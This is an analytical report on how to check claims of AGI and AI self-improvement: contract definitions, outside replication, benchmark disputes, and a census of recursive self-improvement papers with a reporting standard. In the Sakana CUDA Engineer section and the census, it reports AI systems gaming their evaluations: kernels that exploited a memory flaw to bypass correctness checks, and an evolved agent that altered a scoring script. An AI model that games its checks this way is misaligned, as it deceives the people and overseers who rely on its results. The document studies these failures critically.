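For several years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because its contract with Microsoft limited some of Microsoft's rights once it did. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Tech Trenches cites press reports that the 2023 version of the contract tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check such a threshold, but it measures commercial success, so a narrow product could reach it.

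The October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI assigned an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel could have separated the decision from both companies' interests, but its verdict would still have depended on the definition it used. The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026), and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the amendment also removed the panel and any formal duty for OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI.

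Brockman could thus welcome the AGI era in September without triggering contractual consequences or a review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed but said the term still matters to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. A new panel would need members whom neither the developer nor its critics chose alone, access to the version of the system that customers use, and a published definition of AGI that it could not change after seeing the scores.

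### Do critics move the goalposts?

Forrester accuses critics, including Marcus, of raising the standard each time a system gets close to it. It notes that Marcus helped develop the ten-domain definition but then turned to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence than of general intelligence.

The list of ten tasks was already in use by 2025, so Marcus did not invent a harder test in response to Astra. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that Marcus would pay $2,000 to charity if AI could do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and that Brundage would pay $20,000 if it could not, with a panel of judges deciding.

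Forrester is right about how difficult the tasks are. Marcus and Brundage took them from earlier essays with criteria for AGI and for "intelligence on par with leading humans", a level most adults could not reach. Marcus has also supported several standards. In 2022 he proposed that a single system should succeed at three of five tasks, and he later supported the ten tasks and the ten domains. All three standards predate Astra, but a critic with three published standards can still choose among them after seeing what a system can do. This is the same fault as choosing among several analyses. Preregistration addresses it only if the critic names one standard as decisive.

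Developers can also choose their own criteria. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work, its reported contract referred to profit, and Brockman relied on his personal judgement. By September, Huang's argument no longer included the billion-dollar company.

ARC Prize replaces its benchmark whenever systems master it. It has kept the same definition of AGI throughout and never promised that a perfect score would mean AGI, so these replacements mostly don't move the goalposts. However, if the only sign of AGI is that nobody can devise another test that people pass and machines fail, no result can ever establish it. ARC Prize's benchmarks are therefore better for refuting a claim of AGI than for confirming one.

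If a threshold is fixed in advance, people can check whether anyone moved it, but they can still disagree about whether it was the right one. Forrester and Marcus both published their thresholds before Astra existed, and they reached opposite verdicts. To get a result that both sides have to accept, they would need to agree on one threshold before the next model appears. For the ten-domain definition, that threshold could require one named system, in the harness that its developer sells, to do at least as well as the median of 200 university graduates in every domain. The graduates and the system would do the same unpublished tasks under a cost limit set beforehand, and an independent panel would announce the result by a fixed date. Neither the developer nor the critics could then change the list of domains, for example by dropping memory or adding an eleventh.

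## Having the result repeated by outsiders

A replication is a repeat of a result by people who did not produce it and do not depend on its success. Developers can rerun their own loop to see how much its results vary, but any fault in their scoring code will carry over to every rerun. They may also repeat habits they never wrote down, such as restarting a run that begins badly.

A claim of self-improvement can meet a demanding standard of evidence without any outside check. Han and colleagues grade such evidence from L0, a correction that lasts only for the current attempt, to L3, a revised improver that produces larger gains than the original from the same start. They require matched resources and independent tests for L3 but record the evaluator's independence separately, so developers can reach L3 by running a careful same-start comparison themselves.

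### Five kinds of check

Outsiders can check a result in several ways, and each way can miss faults that another would find.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What the developers must release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring saved outputs | A faulty scorer or answer key, and outputs that exploited it | A lucky run, or tasks the model saw in training | Every output, including those from failed runs, with the tasks and the scoring code |
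| Rerunning the developers' code | A result that depended on luck or on unrecorded human help | Mistakes in the code itself | Code, prompts, random seeds, settings, model versions, and the cost and result of every run |
| Rebuilding the method from its description | A gain that came from a bug or an undescribed detail | Flaws in the tests, if the new team reuses them | A full description, all prompts, budgets, and scores from each round to compare with |
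| Testing the system on new tasks | Leaked questions, or changes that suit only the old tasks | Whether the loop would produce such a system again | Access to the frozen system, with its harness and settings |
| Inspecting confidential records | Unreported runs, help from staff, or a flattering baseline | Anything that nobody recorded | Logs, budgets, plans, results of all runs, and time with the staff |

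Failed runs are easy to leave out, but omitting them can change how outsiders interpret a repeat. Suppose the developers of the coding agent ran ten loops, which led it to fix 7 more bugs on average, and published only the best, which led it to fix 13 more. An outsider who reruns the code once will probably get a much smaller gain and may conclude that the code is broken. With all ten results, the outsider would see that a gain of 7 is normal and that the published result was lucky.

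Outsiders can use the costs to match the original budget. The seeds fix random choices such as the order of the tasks, but a model that runs on a provider's computers may still answer differently each time. Outsiders should therefore compare averages over several runs rather than expect identical outputs.

A failed attempt to rebuild the system is the hardest result to interpret. The original gain may have come from a bug, or the new team may have made a mistake of its own. Comparing the scores from each round helps, because it shows where the two versions begin to differ.

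### Deciding whether a repeat agrees

A repeat can give a smaller gain than the original without contradicting it. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be the gains in the original and the repeat, with standard errors *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. If the two tests are independent, the size of the disagreement in standard errors is

*z* = (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>²).

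The coding agent's first audit showed a gain of 11 bugs fixed, with a standard error of about 5. Suppose outsiders test the same agent on 100 other bugs and find a gain of 4, also with a standard error of 5. The two gains differ by 7, and the standard error of that difference is 7.1, so *z* is about 1 and the results are compatible. But the repeat is also compatible with no gain, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The average of the two gains is 7.5, with a standard error of 3.5.

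A repeat needs to be larger than the original to settle whether the gain is real. Even if it is, the repeat will probably show a somewhat smaller gain, because developers are more likely to publish results that luck has raised.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Outsiders overturned part of one prominent result within days by examining saved outputs. On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system for writing faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that do a model's calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Faster kernels would make AI models cheaper to train and run, so the claim was directly relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research.

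*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described an evolutionary loop that generated several versions of a kernel, compared their answers with those of the original program, timed them, and showed the language models some of the correct ones as examples for the next round. The system matched or beat the standard version on 186 of the 250 tasks in a benchmark called KernelBench, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. The paper reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations. The company announced speed-ups "as high as 10—100x", as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025).

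Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* recounts that one user who tried the code from Sakana's system found that it ran three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in the code and said that Sakana should have stopped to think when it ran its benchmark twice "with wildly different results". *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then admitted its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

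*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a fault of this kind. The evaluator first runs the original program, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads the answer from the same place. A kernel that does nothing leaves the old answer there, so it passes the check and is extremely fast. Other kernels passed by calling an existing library instead of doing the calculation themselves.

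NIST, the US standards agency, calls exploiting such loopholes "reward hacking" and notes that researchers have long known about it. A loop that selects for speed will keep any kernel that cheats this way, because it appears to be the fastest so far.

Simple arithmetic can expose some of these kernels. If a chip can read 3 terabytes a second from its memory, a calculation that must read 3 gigabytes takes at least a thousandth of a second. A reported time one-twentieth as long must be wrong, even if the kernel passed the correctness check.

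The retreat did not refute the whole paper. Dropping a handful of fake kernels would hardly change a median over 186 tasks, though it would remove some of the speed-ups that attracted attention. It is unclear how many of the smaller gains were real. *KernelBench*'s own tests also had weaknesses. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of kernels that passed them with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter set of tests.

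Sakana deserves some credit for the speed of the correction. It had released more than 17,000 kernels, which it described as verified, so anyone with a suitable chip could test them. If it had published only the speed-ups, the fault might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI's research chief Mark Chen announced that the company's unreleased o3 model had scored over 25% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. No available system had reached 2%. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch's own test of the released model, published on 18 April 2025, gave a score of around 10%.

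The two tests measured different versions of o3. Chen had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing on each problem. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reports that the version released to customers used less computing and that OpenAI described it as "tuned for speed". The tests may also have used different problems and different software around the model.

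Epoch's result therefore shows that the December score was a poor guide to the product, not that the score was false. Outsiders had to wait four months for a product to test. OpenAI could have avoided most of the confusion by naming the version and the cost per problem in December, then publishing a new score for the released version. A result from an internal model should count as provisional until someone outside has tested that model.

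### Muse Spark 1.1 on Terminal-Bench

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, has two published scores about 7 points apart on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives 69.3%, while Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives 76.2%, with a margin of error of 2.4 points. If both scores have that margin, the gap is about twice the combined margin of 3.4 points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain it.

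The scores come from different harnesses. A comparison of other models on the two lists suggests how much this can matter.

| Model | Harness | Snorkel AI's list | Vals AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminus 2 | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminus 2 | 78.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminus 2 | 66.1% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus 2 | 65.6% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 78.9% | 69.7% |
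| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 83.2% | 57.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | mini-SWE-agent / Terminus 2 | 76.2% | 69.3% |

With Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers, scores on the two lists agree to within about 5 points. With the model companies' own harnesses, they differ by 9 and 26 points, even though each harness has the same name on both lists. Different versions or reasoning settings could explain such gaps, so outsiders need more than a harness's name to repeat a result. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra also varied with the setup, on a different benchmark.

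Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a different set-up for the company's own test. The harness's only tool was a command line, with up to 6 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and Meta averaged the results of five attempts at each task. For rival models' scores on coding tests, Meta mostly used the figures their developers had published. This avoids accusations of testing rivals badly, but every company in the comparison may have chosen its own conditions.

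Hacker News commenter GodelNumbering argued that Meta's limits disqualified its result. By the commenter's count, no task allows 6 cores and only 8 of the 89 allow 8 gigabytes. Extra cores could matter because some tasks involve building software or training a small model before time runs out. Another commenter replied that the limits are only recommendations and that raising them does not change scores significantly.

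Neither comment settles the question. Running Muse Spark five times per task under the official limits and five times under Meta's, with everything else equal, could settle it. At Vals AI's cost of $0.42 per task, each set of runs would come to about $190 in model fees.

### Repeating a self-improvement loop

Outsiders could test CUDA Engineer's kernels, o3 and Muse Spark without repeating the process that produced them. To test a claim about a self-improvement process, they need to run that process themselves.

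Some researchers already run loops that other people designed. Xu, Qin and colleagues ran four self-improving agents, and Gideoni and colleagues ran the evolution system ShinkaEvolve. Both studies are useful outside tests, though Gideoni's team was not wholly independent of ShinkaEvolve's developer.

These experiments are closer to tests on new tasks than to exact repeats. Xu, Qin and colleagues used a different model from the agents' developers, so the lack of general gains in their study doesn't refute the developers' results. To replicate the Darwin Gödel Machine's published gain, outsiders would have to run its loop several times on the original tasks with the original models. They could then change one thing at a time, starting with a test on new tasks.

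Comparisons run by the designers of a competing method need particular care, because they know how to configure their own loop and may spend less time configuring the others. They can reduce this problem by asking the other methods' developers to check the configuration before the run, without giving them a veto over the results.

### What makes a checker independent

A checker's independence depends mainly on four conditions. The checker's income must not be tied to the result, and nobody who does the work should gain if the claim succeeds or fails. The access terms must let the checker choose the tests and see the failed runs, and the checker must be free to publish a bad result.

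FrontierMath shows why funding alone doesn't settle whether a checker is independent. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems, and Epoch admitted that it hadn't made this clear enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch kept a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

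Epoch AI later published a score well below the one OpenAI, its sponsor, had announced, which is good evidence that the funding did not control its findings. But outsiders could not verify that OpenAI kept a verbal promise. A written agreement, announced before the first score, would have been better. Epoch now discloses on its main page the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

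ETV Bharat reports that METR is funded by donations, but its assessment of Anthropic appeared with heavy redactions. METR therefore meets the condition on funding better than the one on publication. It wrote that the public must rely on its judgment "more than we consider ideal".

Critics can have a stake too. Beyer worked for a competitor of Sakana, but readers didn't have to trust him because they could inspect the code and run it. Readers can't check confidential records themselves, so the checker's independence matters much more. In that case, the contract should let the company remove only specified kinds of information, require it to note each removal, and set a deadline after which the checker may publish if the company hasn't responded.

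### Obstacles and partial remedies

#### Cost

Testing a finished system can be cheap. Vals AI reports that one pass through Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks costs about $270 with Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive model on its list. Repeating an improvement loop is much more expensive. Five runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench would cost about $110,000, and five runs of the version without self-modification would add $50,000.

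Outsiders can save money by re-scoring the saved outputs first, since paying for reruns is pointless if the scorer is broken. They can also repeat only the first few rounds of the loop, provided the original developers publish scores from those rounds. A developer who wants to claim that its process is repeatable could set aside money for an outside rerun, held by a third party that pays for the rerun regardless of the result.

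#### Models and tests that change

Developers alter models and eventually retire them. Nobody can repeat the Darwin Gödel Machine's run exactly after the models it used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, become unavailable. Models with public weights avoid this problem because outsiders can keep a copy. For other models, a developer could promise to keep the tested version available to checkers for a fixed period, such as two years.

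Tests also change. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May. In nine of them, software or data on the internet had changed since the tasks were written. According to Snorkel AI, the repairs raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 58.0% to 70.1% in the Claude Code harness, but only from 62.9% to 63.8% in Terminus 2. The model therefore scored lower in Claude Code than in Terminus 2 before the repairs and higher afterwards. A repeat that used the repaired tasks could contradict the original result even if neither team made a mistake. Saving copies of everything a task downloads would prevent some of these changes.

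#### Secrecy and the risk of helping others go faster

Laboratories also withhold methods that could speed up competitors, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's assessment. This reason is especially strong for self-improvement, because fully releasing a successful loop lets anyone run it.

An outside checker must know the methods to repeat the process, but can often check a claim about its results using only numbers, such as the number of failed runs or the size of the gain with its margin of error. Competitors can use even those numbers to work out which approach is worth trying.

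Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with access similar to an employee's, could examine the rest. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic has committed to admitting them and that OpenAI's Sam Altman supports the idea. Evaluators could watch a run from the start, which would make it harder to hide failures or human help. The public still might not learn what they find, so a laboratory could agree in advance to a short list of figures that the evaluators may always publish.

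In a sealed test, an outside body keeps the tasks secret and runs the laboratory's system on them, and the laboratory learns only the score. The outside body doesn't need to see the laboratory's methods. The laboratory could record the questions as they reach its model, so the outside body must either run the test on computers it controls or use tasks it will never use again. A sealed test can confirm how well a system performs, but not how the system reached that level.

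### Acting on a warning before anyone has repeated it

Waiting for a replication makes sense before announcing an achievement, but it can be dangerous when the result is a warning. If a test suggests that a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, repeating the test may take months, and the model may be in use the whole time.

Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the model has the capability in question. Suppose precautions cost *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if it does. They are worth taking when

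*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

For a public claim of success, let *B* be the benefit of announcing a true result now instead of waiting, and *H* the harm from announcing a false one. The claim is worth making when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*).

The same evidence can justify taking precautions but not announcing success. Suppose, using invented figures, that a claim has a 30% chance of being true (*p* = 0.3). If it is true, precautions costing $10 million would prevent a loss of $1 billion, so they are justified at any probability above 1%. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $300 million. An early announcement would bring $5 million if the claim is true and cost $45 million in lost trust if it is false, so it is justified only above 90%. At 30%, it would lose $30 million on average.

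Suppose that an independent repeat gives a positive result 80% of the time if the capability is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. A positive result raises *p* from 30% to 87%, which is still short of the standard for an announcement. A second positive result raises it to 99%. If the first repeat is negative instead, *p* falls to 8%, which is still high enough to justify the precautions.

OpenAI has treated models as "High" risk as a precaution, without proof that they met its definition of that level. Meta similarly added safeguards to Muse Spark 1.1 before release because it could not rule out that the model, without them, reached its "high risk" threshold in cybersecurity. The model solved 92.9% of the hacking puzzles in a benchmark called Cybench, but less than 1% of the tasks in two harder tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. These scores are a reasonable basis for caution, though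 they would be weak evidence for a claim that the model is an expert hacker.

The cost of the precaution also has to count. Otherwise, critics could object that this reasoning justifies almost any precaution if someone imagines a large enough loss. If the company had to withhold the model permanently, at a cost of $400 million, the threshold in the example would rise to 40%, and a probability of 30% would no longer be enough. Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to heed the next alarm. It makes sense to begin with cheap, reversible precautions and have the result repeated while they are in place.

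A warning can also work as advertising, because a company that calls its model dangerous is telling customers that the model is powerful. Companies should therefore publish the evidence behind a warning and not present a precautionary classification as a proven capability.

The lower standard applies only to warnings. Outsiders should test Meta's claim that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" before people rely on it. A mistake could leave a danger in place, and the company has an interest in the answer.

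## What published studies report, and how to read one

Most readers will never rerun an improvement loop or see a laboratory's records, so they have to judge a claim from the published paper, which often leaves out the evidence they need. Chen and colleagues, who separated the five claims about self-improvement, measured how often papers omit it.

### The census

A search on 17 October 2026 of arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, found 173 papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of these, 106 had appeared since the start of September. Papers stayed in the sample if they described a working loop that retained changes, tested the result and claimed an improvement, even if the loop had failed. This excluded surveys, theory and designs that nobody had run, and left 114 studies. Ninety of them call their own system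 recursively self-improving, and the other 24 mention the idea only as motivation.

The table gives the main rates for the 90 studies. The last column comes from a random sample of 29 of the 114, which people coded separately.

| What the study reported | The 90 studies | Human-coded sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Some test beyond the development tasks | 90% | 83% |
| Test tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
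| A comparison run with a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| A null control | 19% | 28% |
| An acceptance rule that allows for chance | 19% | 14% |
| Audits at several rounds | 43% | 45% |
| Two or more audited reruns of the loop | 22% | 14% |
| A same-start comparison at a matched budget | 4 of the 26 claiming a better improver | no estimate |

The first two rows differ by 27 studies. Of these, 14 also used their test tasks to make a choice, such as which version to report. Another 5 held out only part of the headline result, and 8 didn't explain how the test tasks related to the loop. Only 6 of the 90 studies combined audits at several rounds, audited reruns and a matched comparison.

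Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and in 22 of those the researchers' own process won. But 16 of the 23 did not start an earlier and a later improver from the same system. Seven of these compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed frozen, and nine made other comparisons, such as freezing the evaluator. Another three did start both improvers from the same system but didn't state that the budgets were equal. The four that met the full standard still need careful reading. STOP's later improver helped with only one of three models. In Lee and colleagues' study, scores rose when language models did the grading but stayed flat on two benchmarks graded by running code.

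Of the 90 papers, 64 don't report an audit alongside the development scores, so readers can't check whether the development gains carried over. Among the other 26 papers, 22 describe at least one gain that an audit did not fully confirm. This isn't a failure rate for self-improvement loops, because researchers may be more likely to report both scores when they differ, and some of the cases concern a rejected variant or a rival method. It still suggests that a development score without an audit deserves little trust. In one case, an agent evolved by AIDE² compromised the audit itself by altering a scoring script for a held-out test.

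### How reliable the rates are

An AI assistant did most of the coding. It read each paper, filled in 30 items about it and cited the passages behind its answers. To check its work, a person coded 30 randomly chosen studies without seeing the assistant's answers. A third reader then settled their 177 disagreements without knowing whose answer was whose, and sided with the person 174 times. The assistant's answers matched the final ones in 726 of 900 cases, or 81%. The sample later shrank to 29 because one study had never run its loop.

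The assistant was much better on some items than others. It agreed with the person on 97% of the studies about audited reruns, but on only 67% about whether the test tasks were unused. Raw agreement looks high when nearly every study has the same answer, so Chen and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.87 for audited reruns, 0.36 for unused test tasks and 0.25 for matched budgets.

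The sample's rates for unused test tasks and audited reruns are lower than the census's for different reasons. The assistant first credited 19 of the 29 sampled studies with unused test tasks, but the final count was only 12, a large error that makes the studies look better than they are. The assistant was nearly right about audited reruns, crediting 5 studies when the final count was 4, so the sample's rate of 14% may be lower than the census's 22% only because of which studies were drawn.

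Chen and colleagues clarified the rules after seeing these disagreements and recoded the affected items with the assistant's help. Outside the sample, however, people checked only the improver comparisons, so the 60% figure for testing on unused tasks is probably too high. The rate was 45% among the 22 sampled studies that call their own system recursively self-improving. If that held for all 90, about 41 would have tested on unused tasks, not 54. The census probably also understates how often researchers claim more than they test, with a rate of 30% across the 90 studies compared with 55% among those 22.

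The figure of 4 in 26 is more reliable because a second coder independently examined all 26 comparisons. But the sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 34%.

### What the census cannot show

The 81% of studies that report no null control might have passed one, and some researchers may have run one and left it out. The census measures what readers can verify, not how many of the systems improved.

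The search also found only papers that use the phrase. For comparison, Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known works on self-improvement, 18 of them from outside the search. Of the 20, 45% tested on unused tasks, 25% audited two or more reruns and 20% had a matched comparison. Eight claimed a better improver, but only one of those made a comparison from the same starting point at a matched budget. The pattern is similar to that in the search results, but these works are not a random sample of the field either, because another team had picked them as representative.

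Testing practice may be improving. Of the studies posted since the start of September, 66% tested on unused tasks, compared with 46% of earlier studies. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 40 percentage points, so there may have been no change.

### What a paper should report

Chen and colleagues turned their findings into a reporting standard in which the evidence to report depends on the claim. Researchers follow the first row of the table and the rows for the claims they make.

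| Claim | Always report | Report when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim | The claim and its scope, the tasks and graders for development and audit, how the researchers chose the reported version, the number of candidates and seeds, and the cost | Changes to the evaluator, with scores on a fixed reference; human repairs |
| Better product | The original and final systems on unused tasks, and how the audit's grader relates to the development judge | A matched comparison if the loop gets the credit; a null control or a stricter acceptance rule if the loop scored many candidates; a check on any model used as the audit's grader |
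| Accumulating gains | Audit and development scores at rounds named in advance | The number of rounds the claim covers |
| Repeatable gains | At least two audited runs of the whole loop, their spread and the quantity they estimate | The number of runs needed; if reruns cost too much, a claim about one run only |
| Better improver | A same-start comparison at a matched budget, with its uncertainty | Frozen-improver runs as supporting evidence |
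| Compounding | Repeated same-start comparisons, the quantity that should grow, and the total cost | |

A standard set by outsiders is useful because researchers' own criteria can leave something out. For their work on AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues required repeated improvements within a run, a fixed evaluation budget, gains on new tasks and a strong human-built baseline. These criteria are demanding, but none requires a second full run, and the study has no audited reruns.

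#### Wu and colleagues' protocol

Hao Wu and colleagues had already proposed a protocol in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026). As Chen and colleagues describe it, the protocol calls for sealed test tasks, audits at scheduled rounds, repeated runs, a baseline with no updates, a run with a frozen improver, and a paired probe (their name for a same-start comparison). The later standard includes most of these but differs from the protocol in three ways.

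Wu and colleagues accept either a frozen-improver run or a paired probe as a test of the improver, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's frozen run qualifies. Under Chen and colleagues' standard, that run is only supporting evidence. Their stricter standard is right for a claim that the improver got better, because a frozen run doesn't isolate the improver.

Wu and colleagues also treat retention and transfer as a separate kind of gain. Chen and colleagues have no row for it, so an agent that fixes more bugs could meet their product requirements even if it lost the ability to explain code. But Chen and colleagues' standard pays more attention than Wu and colleagues' to whether the audit's grader shares the development judge's errors, and it has a separate row for repeatability.

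#### Requirements beyond performance

Pu and colleagues sort the evidence by what changed, which can be a single update, the systems that inherit it, or the improvement mechanism itself. To test a revised mechanism, they require paired continuations with matched budgets, much like a same-start comparison. They also ask whether the system still meets its safety, security, privacy and fairness constraints, and whether people can still trace, correct and undo its changes.

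This evidence has to come from the same versions of the system as the performance gains. If version ten fixes the most bugs but only version four has passed a security test, nobody has shown that any single version is both better and safe. A system with this gap could still meet Chen and colleagues' standard, because none of the standard's rows covers safety.

Research on robots adds two conditions. Han and colleagues require the later improver to produce a positive gain as well as beat the earlier one. Otherwise, an improver that adds two bugs to an agent would count as progress over one that adds six. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* adds a control in which the improver revises itself using only its earlier knowledge. The normally revised improver must beat both this control and its predecessor, which shows whether what it learned from recent repairs made the difference.

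Researchers can use the claim-by-claim table to choose their main experiments, then add a retention test and safety checks on the same saved versions.

### Reading an announcement

This example, including its figures, is invented. A company called Pellworth has an agent, Quill, that answers business questions by writing database queries. Pellworth announces that Quill "rewrote its own code over 40 rounds and raised its success rate from 38% to 61%. It has become better at improving itself, and its progress is accelerating." The announcement includes a small table.

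| Share of tasks solved | Original agent | Round 20 | Round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 development tasks | 38% | 46% | 61% |
| 400 new tasks, written after the run | 39% | 48% | 50% |

A technical note adds that Pellworth ran the loop once, at a cost of $60,000, and that a program graded the answers against a fixed key. Every agent had one attempt per task, but the round-40 agent used three times as many tokens as the original agent. Engineers repaired the database connection in round 12. From round 20, the agent could rewrite the instructions of its own improver.

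A reader can take the announcement through these questions in order.

1. What does Pellworth claim? It makes three claims: a better product, a better improver and compounding.
2. Did it fix the test in advance? It mentions no dated plan, so it may have tried other loops or other sets of new tasks. It did at least report the last round and not a flattering earlier one.
3. Which score is an audit? Only the second row is. The gain to discuss is therefore 11 points, from 39% to 50%, and not the 23 points in the headline. The fixed answer key is a good sign, provided that its answers are correct.
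4. Could the gain be luck? Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of √(0.39 × 0.61/400 + 0.50 × 0.50/400), or 3.5 points, and an interval from about 4 to 18. The round-40 agent very probably does better on tasks like these.
5. Did both agents have the same resources? No. The original might have done as well with three times the tokens.
6. What produced the gain? Some of it may come from the engineers' repair, which the original agent didn't have.
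7. Does the gain carry over and last? Pellworth tested one kind of task and no earlier abilities, so the claim can't extend beyond questions like these.
8. Would the loop do it again? One run can't answer this.
9. Did the improver get better? Pellworth never gave the original and later improvers the same agent to work on. The supposed acceleration comes from the development scores, which rose by 8 points and then by 15. On new tasks the gains were 9 points and then 2, and the last 2 are well within the noise.
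10. Has anyone outside repeated the result? Nobody has, so even the 11 points depend on Pellworth's own records.

At most, the table shows that one run, with some human help, produced an agent that solves about 11 percentage points more of the new database tasks than the original but uses three times as many tokens.

The cheapest useful experiment is to repair the original agent's database connection and give it three attempts at each of the 400 new tasks, which costs $240 at $0.20 per attempt. The agent would submit the answer that at least two attempts agree on, or the first answer if all three differ, so it wouldn't need the answer key. If the original then solved 42% of the tasks, and the two agents got different results on 20% of them, the round-40 agent would lead by 8 points with a standard error of 2.2. Pellworth could then claim a better product for the same number of tokens. If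 the original solved 49%, the extra attempts and repaired connection would account for nearly all of the gain.

Pellworth's other claims would cost far more to test. Checking whether the gain repeats would take four more full runs and cost $240,000. Comparing the improvers from the same starting point, with five ten-round runs of each, would take 100 rounds and cost $150,000. Testing for compounding would require several such comparisons. Pellworth should withdraw its claims about a better improver and accelerating progress until it has run those experiments.
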